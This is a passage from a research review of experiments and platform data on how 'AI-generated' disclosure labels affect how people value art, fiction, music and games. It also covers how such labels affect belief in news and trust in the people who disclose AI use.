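Khan, Mikalonytė and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing AI art boosts credit, not beauty*, tested a similar disclosure on 774 people in the UK. Participants saw identical paintings and read that the artist had made them by hand, with a standard image generator, or with a system trained on the artist's earlier work. They gave the artist more credit and a stronger claim to authorship for using the personalised system than the standard one, but they did not appreciate the picture more or become more willing to call it "true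 art". These results match Messer's on liking but conflict with them on art status, perhaps because Messer's artist also painted the canvas by hand and explained why he used AI.

Viewers expect less authenticity from commercial pictures. In Messer's third experiment, 159 people saw a collection by an artist who wanted either to express inner feelings or to sell stock images for profit. AI assistance cut recognition from 4.09 to 2.83 for the expressive artist but only from 2.97 to 2.82 for the stock images. Liking fell by 1.63 points for the art and 0.65 for the stock images, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The drops were smaller for the stock images because people found them less authentic than the art even when a human had done everything. An AI label may therefore harm an advertisement or a decorative background less than a painting. The harm may be greater on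 TikTok, where the loss of authenticity could also weaken viewers' parasocial connection, their one-sided emotional bond with a creator.

### The belief that creativity is human

In *Defending humankind*, Millet and colleagues look for the cause in viewers' beliefs about humanity. The task was similar in all four experiments. Participants saw or heard two works, read that a human had made one and an AI the other, and chose the one that inspired more awe (described in Hedrih, 2023, *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable*).

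Four experiments used AI-composed music with 206 Dutch students, human paintings with 298 UK residents, AI paintings with another 404 and art posters with the last 800 participants. In each one, work with the AI label inspired less awe. Participants also thought it less creative in the experiments that reported on creativity, and in the last one they were less likely to want to buy it. The drop in perceived creativity statistically accounted for the drop in awe, which suggests that people are less moved by AI work because they have already judged it less creative.

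Millet and colleagues also measured how strongly people believed that creativity is uniquely human. In the third experiment, only people who scored high on this belief showed the gap in awe. In the fourth, which was larger and preregistered, the gap was wider among these people. The researchers conclude that rating AI art lower helps people defend a worldview that AI has challenged.

The belief that only humans can create clearly affects how people judge AI art, but there is weaker evidence that feeling threatened does. Anyone who holds this belief has a straightforward reason to call an AI picture uncreative, even without feeling threatened. None of the four experiments varied how threatened people felt to see whether the penalty for AI art changed. Hedrih notes that it is still unknown why people with this belief rate AI art lower, and that all the participants came from two wealthy Western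 countries.

### Objections to how companies train image models

Some people object to AI art because developers trained image models on artists' work without asking. When the auction house Christie's sold a collection of AI art in early 2025, more than 6,000 artists protested on these grounds. Ionela Bara, a researcher at ETH Zurich, and her colleagues ran three experiments, each with 100 participants, to see how ordinary viewers respond when they learn about the training. She describes them in Scientific American's *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical*.

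The first used 40 images that DALL-E 3 generated in the style of the Spanish painter Joaquín Sorolla. Half the participants saw only the images. The other half also read a short explanation of how an AI system learns from a large set of art images and their descriptions, which can include artists' names, and then generates new images from prompts. The explanation did not mention consent, copyright or lost work, but people who read it still found the images less morally acceptable, especially when someone stood to gain money or acclaim from them. Bara reports that the images' aesthetic appeal did not change.

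The published abstract of the research, *AI Contextual Information Shapes Moral and Aesthetic Judgements of AI-Generated Visual Art*, describes the result differently. It reports that the information reduced both moral acceptability and aesthetic appeal in contexts such as financial gain and art status. The conference abstract by Bara, Ramsey and Cross, *Investigating the Role of AI-Generated Art in Shaping Moral and Aesthetic Judgments*, may reconcile the two accounts. It lists aesthetic appeal alongside money, prestige and art status as matters on which moral acceptability fell, so participants may have been judging the ethics of presenting such images as beautiful. All three accounts report that moral acceptability fell, but the effect on appeal is uncertain.

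The second experiment added the information that some of the works had sold, been exhibited or won praise, but this did not make them more acceptable to people who knew about the training. The third measured quick associations by showing participants human and AI paintings with pairs of labels such as "AI art" and "good", and asking them to click only when the image and the labels matched. These participants had read nothing about how AI works, and they did not reliably link human art with good or AI art with bad. Bara concludes that people learn their moral resistance to AI art over time. The result is also some evidence against the idea of a deep-seated defence of human creativity, although a quick test on 100 people could miss a weak association.

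Messer's second experiment roughly tests whether objections to how AI is trained lower enjoyment. Participants who understood that the painter's AI had learned from his own pictures had much less reason to object about consent, but they liked the paintings no more than people who thought the AI had learned from images on the internet. Objections to training therefore probably explain little of the drop in liking, and Khan and colleagues' larger study supports this. These objections may still affect whether people think an artist should profit from AI work or win prizes with it.

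### The dispute over the word "bias"

Researchers routinely call the effect of an AI label a bias. In the statistical sense, a bias is a consistent difference in ratings that the label alone produces, and the experiments leave little doubt that there is one. In ordinary speech, the word also implies that viewers are making a mistake. Experiments can't establish that, because it depends on whether a picture's origin is a good reason to value it more or less.

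The argument for calling the change a mistake is that two identical images have the same colours, shapes and composition, so any merit in one is also in the other. On this view, someone who rates them differently must be responding to something outside the picture.

Philosophers debated this argument over forgery long before image generators existed. Denis Dutton's *Artistic Crimes* (1979) begins with Han van Meegeren, a Dutch painter who took revenge on the critics who had ignored him by forging a Vermeer. In 1937 a leading authority praised the picture as Vermeer's masterpiece. Van Meegeren confessed only after the Second World War, when he was tried for selling a national treasure to the enemy because one of his forgeries had reached Hermann Göring. Alfred Lessing and Arthur Koestler argued that because the canvas looked the same after the confession as before, its origin could make no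 aesthetic difference. Koestler thought that anyone who wants an original but not a copy they can't tell from it is confused or a snob.

Dutton replies with an imaginary recording of Liszt's piano studies. A listener admires the pianist's speed, then learns that the pianist played at practice tempo and engineers sped up the tape. He loses his enthusiasm, although the sound is the same. Dutton thinks this is reasonable, because the listener had admired a feat that the pianist didn't perform. He extends the point to every art. A painter solves problems within certain limits, and viewers can't fully understand the painting without some idea of what the painter did. A forgery is wrong, on this view, because it misrepresents an achievement.

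He also borrows an example from the philosopher John Dewey, in which an object that people enjoyed as a primitive artefact turns out to be a natural accident. They can still call it jagged, fragile or perhaps even graceful, but no longer witty or economical, because those words credit a maker.

If Dutton is right, viewers who think a picture less skilful or profound after learning that AI made it are revising a judgement that rested on a false belief. But his argument doesn't justify every lower rating. Brightness is a property of the image, not an achievement, so Horton and colleagues' participants had no good reason to rate pictures as less bright when they were labelled as AI-made. The overall pattern fits Dutton's argument better, since the label lowers ratings of meaning, skill and price more than ratings of liking and beauty.

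Knowing a work's origin also affects how people respond to human art. In *The impact of contextual information on aesthetic engagement of artworks*, Darda and Chatterjee (2023) found that people liked Jackson Pollock's abstract paintings more, and thought them more interesting, when they read about both the artist and the technique. The response to an AI label may therefore reflect a general interest in how works are made rather than a special prejudice against machines. Koestler could answer that people are also confused when they let such information affect their response to Pollock.

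Khan and colleagues' findings are harder to reconcile with the achievement view. Their participants gave the artist more credit for using a personalised system but did not appreciate the picture any more. If people were only adjusting their ratings to the size of the achievement, both ratings should have risen. Something else seems to hold appreciation down, and it could be ordinary prejudice against AI.

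The achievement view also doesn't settle how much an artist who uses AI has achieved. In 2022 Jason Allen won an art competition with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, an image made with the generator Midjourney. The philosopher Anthony Cross rejects the claim that it wasn't art. He argues that if Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain*, a factory-made urinal that Duchamp signed and submitted for exhibition, counts as art, then Allen's picture should too. A more common complaint was that Allen had deceived the judges, who did not know about Midjourney. Dutton's argument supports this complaint, which disclosure would have answered.

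### What each view implies for labels

If identical images deserve identical ratings, labelling an obviously imaginary picture lowers viewers' enjoyment and deprives the creator of approval the picture had earned, without protecting anyone from deception. Platforms should then put the notice in a menu for those who want it and save visible labels for lifelike scenes, where origin affects whether viewers should believe what they see. YouTube's exemption for clearly unrealistic work is close to this policy.

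If a work is partly an achievement, viewers need to know that AI was used to judge it properly, even when the picture shows a unicorn. Some respondents in Chen and colleagues' data had as their favourite picture an AI image that they took for human work. By that standard, they were in the same position as Dutton's listener. On Koestler's view, they had lost nothing, and a label would only have spoiled their pleasure.

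The achievement view requires a label to say more than "AI-generated". Dutton did not object to the sped-up recording itself, and expected that listeners might come to admire skilful tempo engineering if the album credited the engineers. The equivalent for a picture would be a credit line stating which parts the artist drew and which AI generated. Messer's results suggest that a fuller account would improve people's opinion of the work as art, but probably wouldn't make them like it more.

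Viewers who object to how image models are trained need another kind of information. In an essay on AI art, the Prindle Institute (2025) asks how critics would feel about a model trained only on public-domain works, and urges people to separate economic objections from aesthetic ones. Viewers can't learn from an "AI-generated" label whether the developer used public-domain paintings or copied living artists' work without permission.

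## Do stories, music and games suffer the same penalty?

Viewers can take in a picture within seconds, but a short story takes minutes and a game can take days. The extra time could make the penalty larger or smaller. Wang, Cao and colleagues found that an AI label hurt paintings more when people had time to think about their meaning, so the label might hurt a story more than a picture. But a longer work also gives people more to judge besides its maker, so the label might matter less by the end.

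The evidence is much better for writing than for music or games. Researchers have run large experiments on stories and poems, while the evidence on music is mostly surveys and one streaming company's figures. The evidence on games comes from store data, and labelled and unlabelled games may differ in many ways besides the label.

### Sixteen experiments on writing

Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,491 participants for *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026), published in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*. Participants read a poem or short story, usually written by ChatGPT, and rated its quality, its creativity and how much they enjoyed it. Some were told that AI wrote the text and others that a human did, but both groups read the same text.

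The AI label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average. *The authenticity penalty*, a trade-magazine summary of the research, gives the effect size as 0.24 and reports that the drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 16 experiments. A randomly chosen rating from the "human" group would be higher than one from the "AI" group about 57 times in 100, by the formula used above for pictures.

In March 2023, the same three researchers reported in *Art-ificial Intelligence* that they had found no meaningful penalty for short stories but a clear one for emotional first-person poems. They suggested that people mind AI authorship when the writing seems distinctly human. Their later experiments didn't support this. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes five in which they compared poetry with prose, first person with third, and different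 emotional tones, and replaced the human characters with aliens, animals or robots. None of these changes reliably reduced the penalty.

The researchers then tried to remove it by other means:

- In an experiment with 3,590 people, some judged the text as art and others judged its coherence and logic. Both groups marked the AI-labelled version down.
- In five more, participants read articles about AI's emotional or intellectual abilities, or met an AI with a name, a gender and a backstory. The articles changed what people thought of AI but not how they rated its writing, and the backstories gave inconsistent results.
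- In three others, some participants read that a person had written the story with AI as a tool. They rated it as harshly as if AI had written it alone. Some of these stories were award-winning work by human authors, so weak AI prose can't explain the result.

Two further experiments, with 423 and 1,280 people, tested whether the label gives readers mixed feelings. It simply made their opinions more negative.

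Of the explanations the researchers measured, authenticity fitted best. Their pooled estimate of the label's total effect was −0.327, of which −0.292, about nine tenths, was accounted for by how authentic the writing seemed. The remainder was too small to distinguish from zero. Messer used the same method for paintings, and it has the same weakness here.

Todasco, by contrast, found no systematic drop in ratings among 254 readers of short stories. The two results are compatible, because an experiment needs about 270 people in each group, more than Todasco had in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.24 standard deviations.

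The data are also getting old. The experiments ran from March 2023 to June 2024, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. The penalty held steady over those 15 months, but readers have since had more than two years to get used to AI writing.

### Paying for the ending

Readers who rate a story lower might still want to finish it. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested this in December 2024 on 654 Americans. Participants read a short biography of the author Jason Brown, then the first part of a story that GPT-4 had written in his style. Half were told that ChatGPT was the author, and the rest were left to assume it was Brown.

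The researchers stopped the story where a professor begins to answer a student's email, and asked what people would give to read the end. Participants could offer part of a 50-cent bonus or up to six minutes of typing out text. A computer then drew an amount at random, and anyone who had offered at least that much gave up the drawn amount and read on. Under this rule people do best by offering exactly what the ending is worth to them, because they may lose the ending if they offer less and give up too much for it if they offer more.

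The AI label lowered ratings of the story by 0.28 standard deviations, close to the average that Raj and colleagues found. It had almost no effect on how much money or typing time people offered, with the two groups' averages differing by 0.2 cents and 0.04 minutes. The sample was large enough to rule out a drop in willingness to pay of more than 0.18 standard deviations. The AI group spent only about 2% less time reading.

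Afterwards, 36.6% of participants said they would pay more for human writing. In this group, the AI label lowered ratings by half a standard deviation, but those who saw the label offered about as much as those who didn't.

The study used a single story, and its design favoured the AI version in one respect. People made their offers halfway through, when they were already curious about the ending, whereas someone browsing a list of labelled stories decides before reading any of them. The label may also have affected readers' attention, as those in the AI group were 6.6 percentage points less likely to remember who had said a particular line.

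### Poems with no author's name

All of these experiments hold the text constant, so they measure the label's effect but not whether people prefer AI or human writing when they don't know who wrote it. For poetry, they may prefer AI writing. Abel and Johnson cite earlier research in which people rated poems lower when told that AI had written them, but higher when AI really had.

If that is right, a labelled AI poem loses some appeal because of its label and gains some from its text, and it beats a human poem only if the gain is larger. The gain probably depends partly on who is reading. Abel and Johnson note that non-experts struggle to tell AI poems from human ones, and someone who reads poetry every week might judge differently. They also noted in January 2025 that nobody had yet tested fiction as thoroughly as poetry.

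### Music

The most direct evidence on labelled music is the experiment by Millet and colleagues, described above, in which students found music less awe-inspiring when it was credited to AI. The students chose between two pieces, and such comparisons tend to enlarge the penalty. We therefore can't tell from this result how large the penalty is for someone playing one song.

The French streaming service Deezer has the most detailed record of what happens when a platform labels music. It has used software to detect fully AI-generated tracks since January 2025 and has tagged them for listeners since that June. The software looks for usually inaudible traces that music generators such as Suno and Udio leave in the sound. Deezer says in *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) that the software misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones.

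Deezer (2025) received about 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in November 2025, or 34% of all uploads. By October 2026 it was receiving nearly 90,000 a day, and they made up more than half of all uploads on peak days, according to Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026). At that volume, the stated error rates would mean about 180 missed AI tracks a day and fewer than ten human tracks wrongly flagged as AI.

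Fully AI-generated tracks account for only 1–3% of streams on Deezer, and the company judged up to 85% of those streams in 2025 to be fraudulent, typically fake plays meant to collect royalties. If that rate still holds, genuine listening to AI tracks could be as low as 0.15–0.45% of all streams.

This low share doesn't measure the size of a disclosure penalty. Deezer also removes AI tracks from its recommendations and editors' playlists, and says this keeps the share low. Most of the uploads may also be poor or made only for fraud, in which case few people would play them even without a tag.

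Many people end up with AI music when nothing steers them away from it. Of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In Ipsos's second survey for Deezer (2026), 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained none. These are different groups of people, but if they were alike, at least 31% of users would have an AI track without knowing it. However, a single track in a large library was enough to count, and a recommendation system may have put it there.

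The same survey suggests that labels would change some people's behaviour. About 41% of streaming users would like to filter out fully AI-generated music, and Deezer has promised to add the option before the end of 2026. But 61% would listen to such music at least once out of curiosity, 5 percentage points fewer than a year earlier. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) describes an American survey by the data company Luminate in which interest in AI music also fell between May and November, while about a third of people were indifferent.

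In Ipsos's first survey for Deezer, 97% of people failed a listening test. The test used only three samples of rock, two of them AI-generated and one from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025).

The 3% who succeeded are also fewer than guessing should produce, since someone who flipped a coin for each clip would get all three right one time in eight. Either the poll counted "don't know" as a failure, or something misled people, such as a habit of assuming that a person made whatever they hear. The test shows that these AI clips passed as human for most listeners, but not how people would do with a singer they know well, or with jazz.

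### Games

Since January 2024, Steam, the main online store for PC games, has required developers to disclose on a game's store page how they used generative AI. The blogger fragwyz checked 53,597 releases for *Three years of AI on Steam* and found that about one new game in three carried the notice by mid-2026.

Games with an AI notice sell worse on Steam, judging by their number of reviews, which analysts use because Steam doesn't publish sales. Burton's *AI in Games* (2025), an analysis for the market-data firm Game Oracle, counted the reviews that paid games received in their first month. Games with the notice averaged 4 reviews and the others averaged 7, Notebookcheck reports. After adjusting for publisher, the developer's experience and type of game, Burton estimated from 9,879 games that AI use cut reviews by about 53%, according to PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds 'AI stigma' on Steam*.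 Fragwyz compared games released in the same month and found that those with the notice reached 100 reviews at about 55% of the rate of the others.

Neither analysis can separate the effect of the label from the effect of the game itself. Burton treated the notice as a sign that the developer had used AI, so the 53% covers everything that comes with AI use, including any effect on quality. Burton calculates that a hidden factor could fully explain the gap only if it nearly tripled the odds of AI use and also cut reviews by 22%. A small budget might do both, because a developer who can't pay an illustrator has a strong reason to generate the art and less to spend on testing and advertising.

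Fragwyz's analysis of the notices supports this suspicion. Among games that disclosed AI use, 35% of the flops had a notice of ten words or fewer, compared with 13% of the successes. The flops relied more on AI art, while the successes were three times as likely to mention AI voices or translation.

A survey by the newsletter GameDiscoverCo gives another reason to doubt that the label causes the whole drop. Gamereactor's *Only 8% of Steam users say they wouldn't buy a game* reports that 31% of Steam users react negatively to an AI notice and that 8% would refuse to buy under any circumstances. Even if all of the 31% stayed away, a game would lose less than a third of its buyers, far less than the 53% drop. Steam promotes games that sell well early, which could magnify a small loss, but the gap is wide enough that weaker games probably explain much of it.

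*Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (Bazzaz and Cooper, 2026) analysed 508,192 reviews, which show what players think after getting a game. Players recommended the game in 68.4% of reviews for games with an AI notice, compared with 86.3% for games with procedural generation, an older technique in which a developer's own rules build levels or landscapes. The gap was 8 points among paid games and 33 among free ones.

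Procedurally generated games are a demanding comparison because players apply that tag themselves and, in some genres, see it as an attraction. Comparisons with ordinary games give smaller gaps. Among games with at least 100 reviews in Game Oracle's data, 84.6% of ratings were positive for games with the notice and 88.3% for those without it. In *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development*, Madanamootoo and Alla (2026) found that the typical AI-disclosing game had 85.9% positive ratings, about the same as the rest of the catalogue, though both have co-founded companies in the field, one of which sells AI planning tools to developers.

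Few players complain about AI directly. Only 4.7% of the reviews of AI-disclosing games in Bazzaz and Cooper's data mentioned it, and about half of those still recommended the game. Excluding the reviews that mentioned AI would raise the overall recommendation rate from 68.4% to only about 69.3%. The other reviewers who disliked the games either had ordinary reasons or let the notice lower their opinion without saying so. Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic (2026), in *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam*, also found little difference. Words associated with complaints about AI made up 5 points more in negative reviews of labelled games, but the margin of error ran from −3 to +13. Their list included "lazy" and "soulless", which players also use about games made entirely by hand.

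Some players penalise a game for the AI label itself. One reviewer in Bazzaz and Cooper's sample thought a game was close to perfect but refused on moral grounds to recommend it because some of its background artwork was AI-generated. A "not recommended" review on Steam can therefore be a protest by someone who enjoyed the game.

Valve's rules make a better test possible. Fragwyz found that 22% of the higher-earning AI games added the notice after release, many of them around the time Valve rewrote the policy in January 2026. Comparing a game's reviews before and after it added the notice would hold the game constant, at least where the developer wasn't responding to a scandal.

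### How the sizes compare

The effect size of 0.24 for writing is in the same small range as de Rooij's pooled penalty for liking and beauty in visual art. The extra time a story takes doesn't seem to enlarge the penalty, though the experiments with paintings might have suggested it would. But the texts were short (Abel and Johnson's story was under 1,000 words), and these results may not hold for a reader 200 pages into a novel.

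Players who spend longer with games that disclose AI use like them better. When Bazzaz and Cooper excluded reviews written after less than two hours of play, the recommendation rate for these games rose from 69.1% to 79.5%, while the rate for procedurally generated games rose from 86.7% to 91.0%. The label's effect may wear off with play, but it is equally possible that players who dislike a game quit within Steam's two-hour refund window and only satisfied players continue.

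Partial use of AI seems to matter differently in each art form. In Messer's study, people liked a painter only slightly less for getting an idea from a chatbot, but much less for letting AI arrange the composition. In writing, Raj and colleagues found the full penalty even when a person had used AI as a tool. This may be because readers can't picture which sentences the person wrote, whereas anyone can imagine a painter working on a canvas. Listeners also distinguish between uses of AI. In the 2026 Deezer survey, 54% thought it unacceptable for their favourite artist to use AI to make a whole track with little human involvement, but 45% accepted AI for producing, mixing or mastering one. The survey asked for opinions about artists and didn't require anyone to listen to the resulting music.

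## Do labels make people trust the content, or its maker, less?

An AI label can make viewers doubt the claim in a post, think less of the person or organisation behind it, or distrust the label itself. Researchers have studied all three effects, mostly with news and political messages, and losing one kind of trust doesn't imply losing the others. For instance, people can rate an article as less accurate but support the policy it describes just as much.

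### Belief in labelled news and arguments

The best evidence on ordinary readers comes from *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025). Most experiments on labels use volunteers from online panels, but this one used a panel recruited by randomly sampling British addresses. In mid-2024, 3,861 adults read an article, styled as a BBC News story, about universal basic income, a policy of paying everyone a regular sum whatever they earn. For half the readers, the article ended with the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence" and a small AI icon. The others saw no notice.

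| What readers rated | Scale | Change with the AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the article | 5 points | −0.16 |
| Interest in learning more about the policy | 4 points | −0.10 |
| Support for the policy | 5 points | −0.02 (not reliable) |
| Concern about misinformation in online news | 5 points | −0.01 (not reliable) |

The label caused a clear but small drop in perceived accuracy, equivalent to one reader in six rating the article a point lower. The researchers also expected the label to make people warier of online news in general, as misinformation warnings sometimes do, but it didn't.

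Part of the penalty may come from unfamiliarity with AI. Before the article, half the participants read a short note explaining what generative AI is and that news organisations had started to use it. The label's effect on accuracy ratings was 0.16 points smaller among people who had read the note, the opposite of what Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt expected. The effect averaged 0.16 across everyone, which implies roughly 0.24 without the note and 0.08 with it. Just over half of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI, or weren't sure, so the note may have made the label less surprising. If that is right, the penalty has probably shrunk since 2024 as AI has become more familiar. The note's effect was only just significant, though, and it made no difference to the label's effect on the other three ratings.

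Readers may also find a labelled argument as convincing as an unlabelled one. For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues recruited 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Participants rated their support for a position from 0 to 100, read an argument for it written by GPT-4o, and rated their support again. The positions included that colleges should pay athletes salaries and that social media platforms should be liable for users' harmful posts, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written the argument, some read that a human policy expert had, and the rest read nothing about the author.

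The arguments moved support by 9.74 points on average, and labelling them as AI-generated made no reliable difference. The label's estimated effect, compared with no label, was +0.1 points, with a margin of error from −1.7 to +2.0, so it probably didn't remove much more than a sixth of the arguments' effect. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so few had overlooked it. Only older participants reacted worse to the AI label than to the human one, by about 3 points.

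Gallegos and colleagues also found that labels did not reduce perceived accuracy, which conflicts with the British result. The word "expert" in their label may have reassured the American participants, whereas the British label named ChatGPT, which only 58% of the British public had heard of at the time. The American participants were also volunteers from an online panel, and probably more used to AI than the average Briton.

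The two experiments agree on opinions about policy. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt suggest that people's support for a policy depends on settled political views that one article can't shift. That can't explain the American result, because those messages shifted people's views by almost ten points. Gallegos and colleagues' explanation fits better. Their messages relied on evidence and logic, which readers can judge for themselves regardless of who wrote them, and they expect a label might weaken a message built on personal stories more. This is consistent with the fiction and poetry experiments described above, where a label lowered ratings.

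In an experiment by other researchers, described in the review *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), people judged arguments credited to AI significantly less persuasive than identical ones credited to a human, especially a human expert. But Gallegos and colleagues cite earlier work in which ratings of a political message did not reliably predict how far it changed minds, which is why they measured support before and after. Similarly, in another experiment in the review, people who learned that advice came from AI thought its source less competent, but they rated the advice just as highly and were as willing to use it.

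### Why origin is a poor guide to truth

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested how AI labels on images affect belief in the claims posted with them. In April 2025 they showed 24 social-media-style posts to 1,354 people from the United States and the EU and asked whether they believed each claim. The claims were true or false and the images AI-generated or human-made, with six posts for each combination. One group saw no labels, and another saw the words "AI-Generated" on every AI image. For a further group, a third of the posts were wrongly marked, with either a label on a human-made image or no label on an AI image.

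The table gives one of their posts for each combination, and the change in belief among people who saw labels.

| | Human-made image | AI-made image |
|---|---|---|
| **True claim** | People tried to save ballots from arson in Vancouver, Washington. No reliable change. | Lady Gaga will appear in the second season of *Wednesday*. Fewer people believed posts of this kind, so the labels misled them. |
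| **False claim** | Someone saw a previously unknown species in Chernobyl. More people believed posts of this kind, so the labels misled them. | A migrant mob stormed a hospital in Birmingham, England. Fewer people believed posts of this kind, so the labels helped them. |

The pattern suggests that people treated the label as a sign that the claim was false. The researchers had hoped that labels might instead make people think harder about every claim and judge them all better.

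Someone who disbelieved every labelled post and believed all the rest would have judged 12 of the 24 correctly, no better than tossing a coin. Such a rule could do better or worse on a real platform, depending on the mix of posts. Suppose, as an invented example, that a feed contains 100 posts:

- 60 true claims with human-made images
- 20 false claims with human-made images
- 5 true claims with AI images
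- 15 false claims with AI images

If the platform labels every AI image correctly, the rule gives the right answer for 75 posts (the 60 and the 15), while believing everything gives it for 65. The label helps, though someone following the rule still believes 20 of the 35 false claims. If instead 15 of the AI images illustrated true claims and 5 illustrated false ones, the rule would be right for 65 posts and believing everything would be right for 75. In general, the rule beats believing everything only when more than half the labelled posts are false. The more people use AI to illustrate ordinary, accurate posts, the worse the label becomes as a guide to truth, even if every label is correct.

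The effects in the survey were small. People correctly rejected 84.9% of false claims with a labelled AI image and 82.1% when the image had no label. To sum up all four cases, the researchers used a measure from signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell true from false from a general tendency to believe or doubt:

d′ = z(share of true claims believed) − z(share of false claims believed)

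Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. A person who believes true and false claims equally often scores 0. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 in the groups that saw them, a difference that only just reached significance. Given how cautious participants were overall, this is roughly the difference between believing 41% of the true claims and 24% of the false ones, and believing 40% and 25%. Labels therefore did slightly more harm than good in this mix of posts, mainly by moving mistakes from one kind of post to another. (The rise in belief in unlabelled false posts is part of a wider question about works without labels, which a later section covers.)

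The researchers could not find enough true claims with AI images on fact-checking sites, so they took false posts and rewrote the captions to make them true. This is a weakness of the survey because participants may have found it odd that anyone would illustrate real news this way. True claims with AI images could become more common as news outlets and ordinary users get used to AI pictures.

People in China reacted very differently in an experiment on written posts between March and May 2024. The researchers used GPT-4 to write eight short posts about food safety and disease prevention in the style of Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X. Four were accurate, and the other four repeated rumours that an official fact-checking site had debunked. A red notice that the platform had detected AI-generated content appeared at random on some posts. The 433 participants rated each post's credibility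 from 1 to 5.

The notice lowered the credibility of accurate posts by about 0.21 points and raised that of false ones by about 0.71 points, a figure implied by the published estimates. Without the notice, people rated accurate posts about 0.84 points above false ones, a gap that disappeared when the notice was shown. This is much worse than in the European and American survey, where labels at least made people more doubtful of false claims that came with AI images.

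The researchers suggest that the notice led people to think of machines as objective, and that people in China view AI more favourably. Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *See, trust, and interact*, cite a 2025 survey in which 87% of people in China trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. Belief in false posts also rose less among people with more negative views of AI, though only for one of the two topics.

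Culture may not be the whole explanation. When Chen, Lai and colleagues tested 60 high-school students in the Chinese province of Henan, a simple label made them trust AI chatbots' replies more but news posts with AI images less. This suggests that people react differently to labels on different kinds of content, though the evidence is weak because each group had only about 20 students. The Weibo experiment used only four false posts, which the researchers chose from ones an earlier group had found unconvincing, so ratings had more room to rise than to fall. Until someone repeats that experiment with other posts, it is better evidence that a label can backfire than of how often labels do.

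### Trust in the person who discloses

People seem to consistently lose others' trust when they disclose that they used AI. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants in total. In each experiment, people trusted those who disclosed AI use less than those who did not. The tasks ranged from writing and data analysis to art, and the people who disclosed included professors, managers, analysts and creative workers. An article from the researchers' university, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), reports that trust fell by 16% among students whose professor used AI for grading, by 18% among investors in firms that disclosed AI in their advertisements, and by 20% among clients of graphic designers.

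*The transparency dilemma* reports in its abstract that people who disclosed using AI were trusted less whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Softer wording, such as saying that they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had checked the result, didn't help. Participants who liked technology or thought AI was accurate also trusted people less for disclosing, but the drop was somewhat smaller.

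Schilke's explanation is that disclosing AI use probably earns some trust for honesty, but that learning about the AI use reduces trust by more. In their 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann asked people in writing about their concerns and then tested those concerns in an experiment. People who disclosed AI use seemed less typical of their profession, less committed to the work and less authentic, and these impressions accounted for the loss of trust. For example, a human resources manager who uses ChatGPT to shortlist candidates may seem to be avoiding the judgement that colleagues expect of her. As with Messer's painters, the method can't rule out that people who already distrust someone then describe that person as uncommitted.

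Trust fell most when somebody else revealed the AI use. Whether a person does better by disclosing depends on how likely exposure is. Counting only trust, disclosure is the better choice when

chance of exposure > loss from disclosing / loss from exposure

Suppose disclosing AI use lowers clients' trust in a designer by 20%, as in the experiment, and exposure would lower it by 30%, an invented figure. Disclosure then preserves more trust on average only if the chance of exposure is above two in three. If exposure is only slightly worse than disclosure, disclosing is better only when exposure is almost certain. Schilke and Reimann point out that the loss of trust can encourage people to hide their AI use and can penalise those who follow the rules. In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), they add that the threat of exposure can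 persuade people to comply if an organisation enforces its policy strictly, for example with AI detectors.

When TikTok adds the label "Contains AI-generated media" to a video whose creator disclosed nothing, viewers who notice the wording may feel that the creator has been exposed. If Schilke and Reimann's results apply here, this should harm the creator's reputation more than the label "Creator labeled as AI-generated" would. This is a guess, because their experiments didn't test platform labels and mostly concerned people with something at stake, such as clients, students and investors. A viewer scrolling past a stranger's picture has much less reason to care whether its maker is reliable, though a follower with a parasocial connection to the creator may have more.

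News organisations also lose trust when they disclose using AI, although their reasons for using it make some difference. *Perceived Legitimacy Matters* (Li and Lu, 2026) tested 1,171 people and found that AI-generated images lowered trust in a news organisation compared with real photographs, however the organisation disclosed them. People responded better when it explained that it had used AI to protect victims' privacy than when it mentioned saving money or gave a bare notice. The preprint *Feeling iffy about generative AI* also reports lower trust for every kind of disclosure by journalists, with the size of the effect depending on readers' politics, attitudes to AI and knowledge of it.

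### Trust in the label

People can also distrust the label, or the company that applies it. Before their survey, Höltervennhoff and colleagues held five online discussion groups with 18 people from the EU and the United States. Most liked the idea of labels, mainly as a way to spot deception or protect less experienced relatives, but they had doubts about how labels would work in practice. Half worried that platforms would use the power to label for their own ends. The participants thought self-disclosure by creators was the least reliable method, since anyone can lie. Many favoured metadata, although some were surprised at how easy it is to remove.

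Some participants had not realised that a platform could wrongly label a real photograph as AI-generated. One group worried that mislabelled historic pictures could lead people to question events like the Holocaust or the attacks of 11 September 2001. Half the participants still thought that failing to label an AI image was the more worrying mistake.

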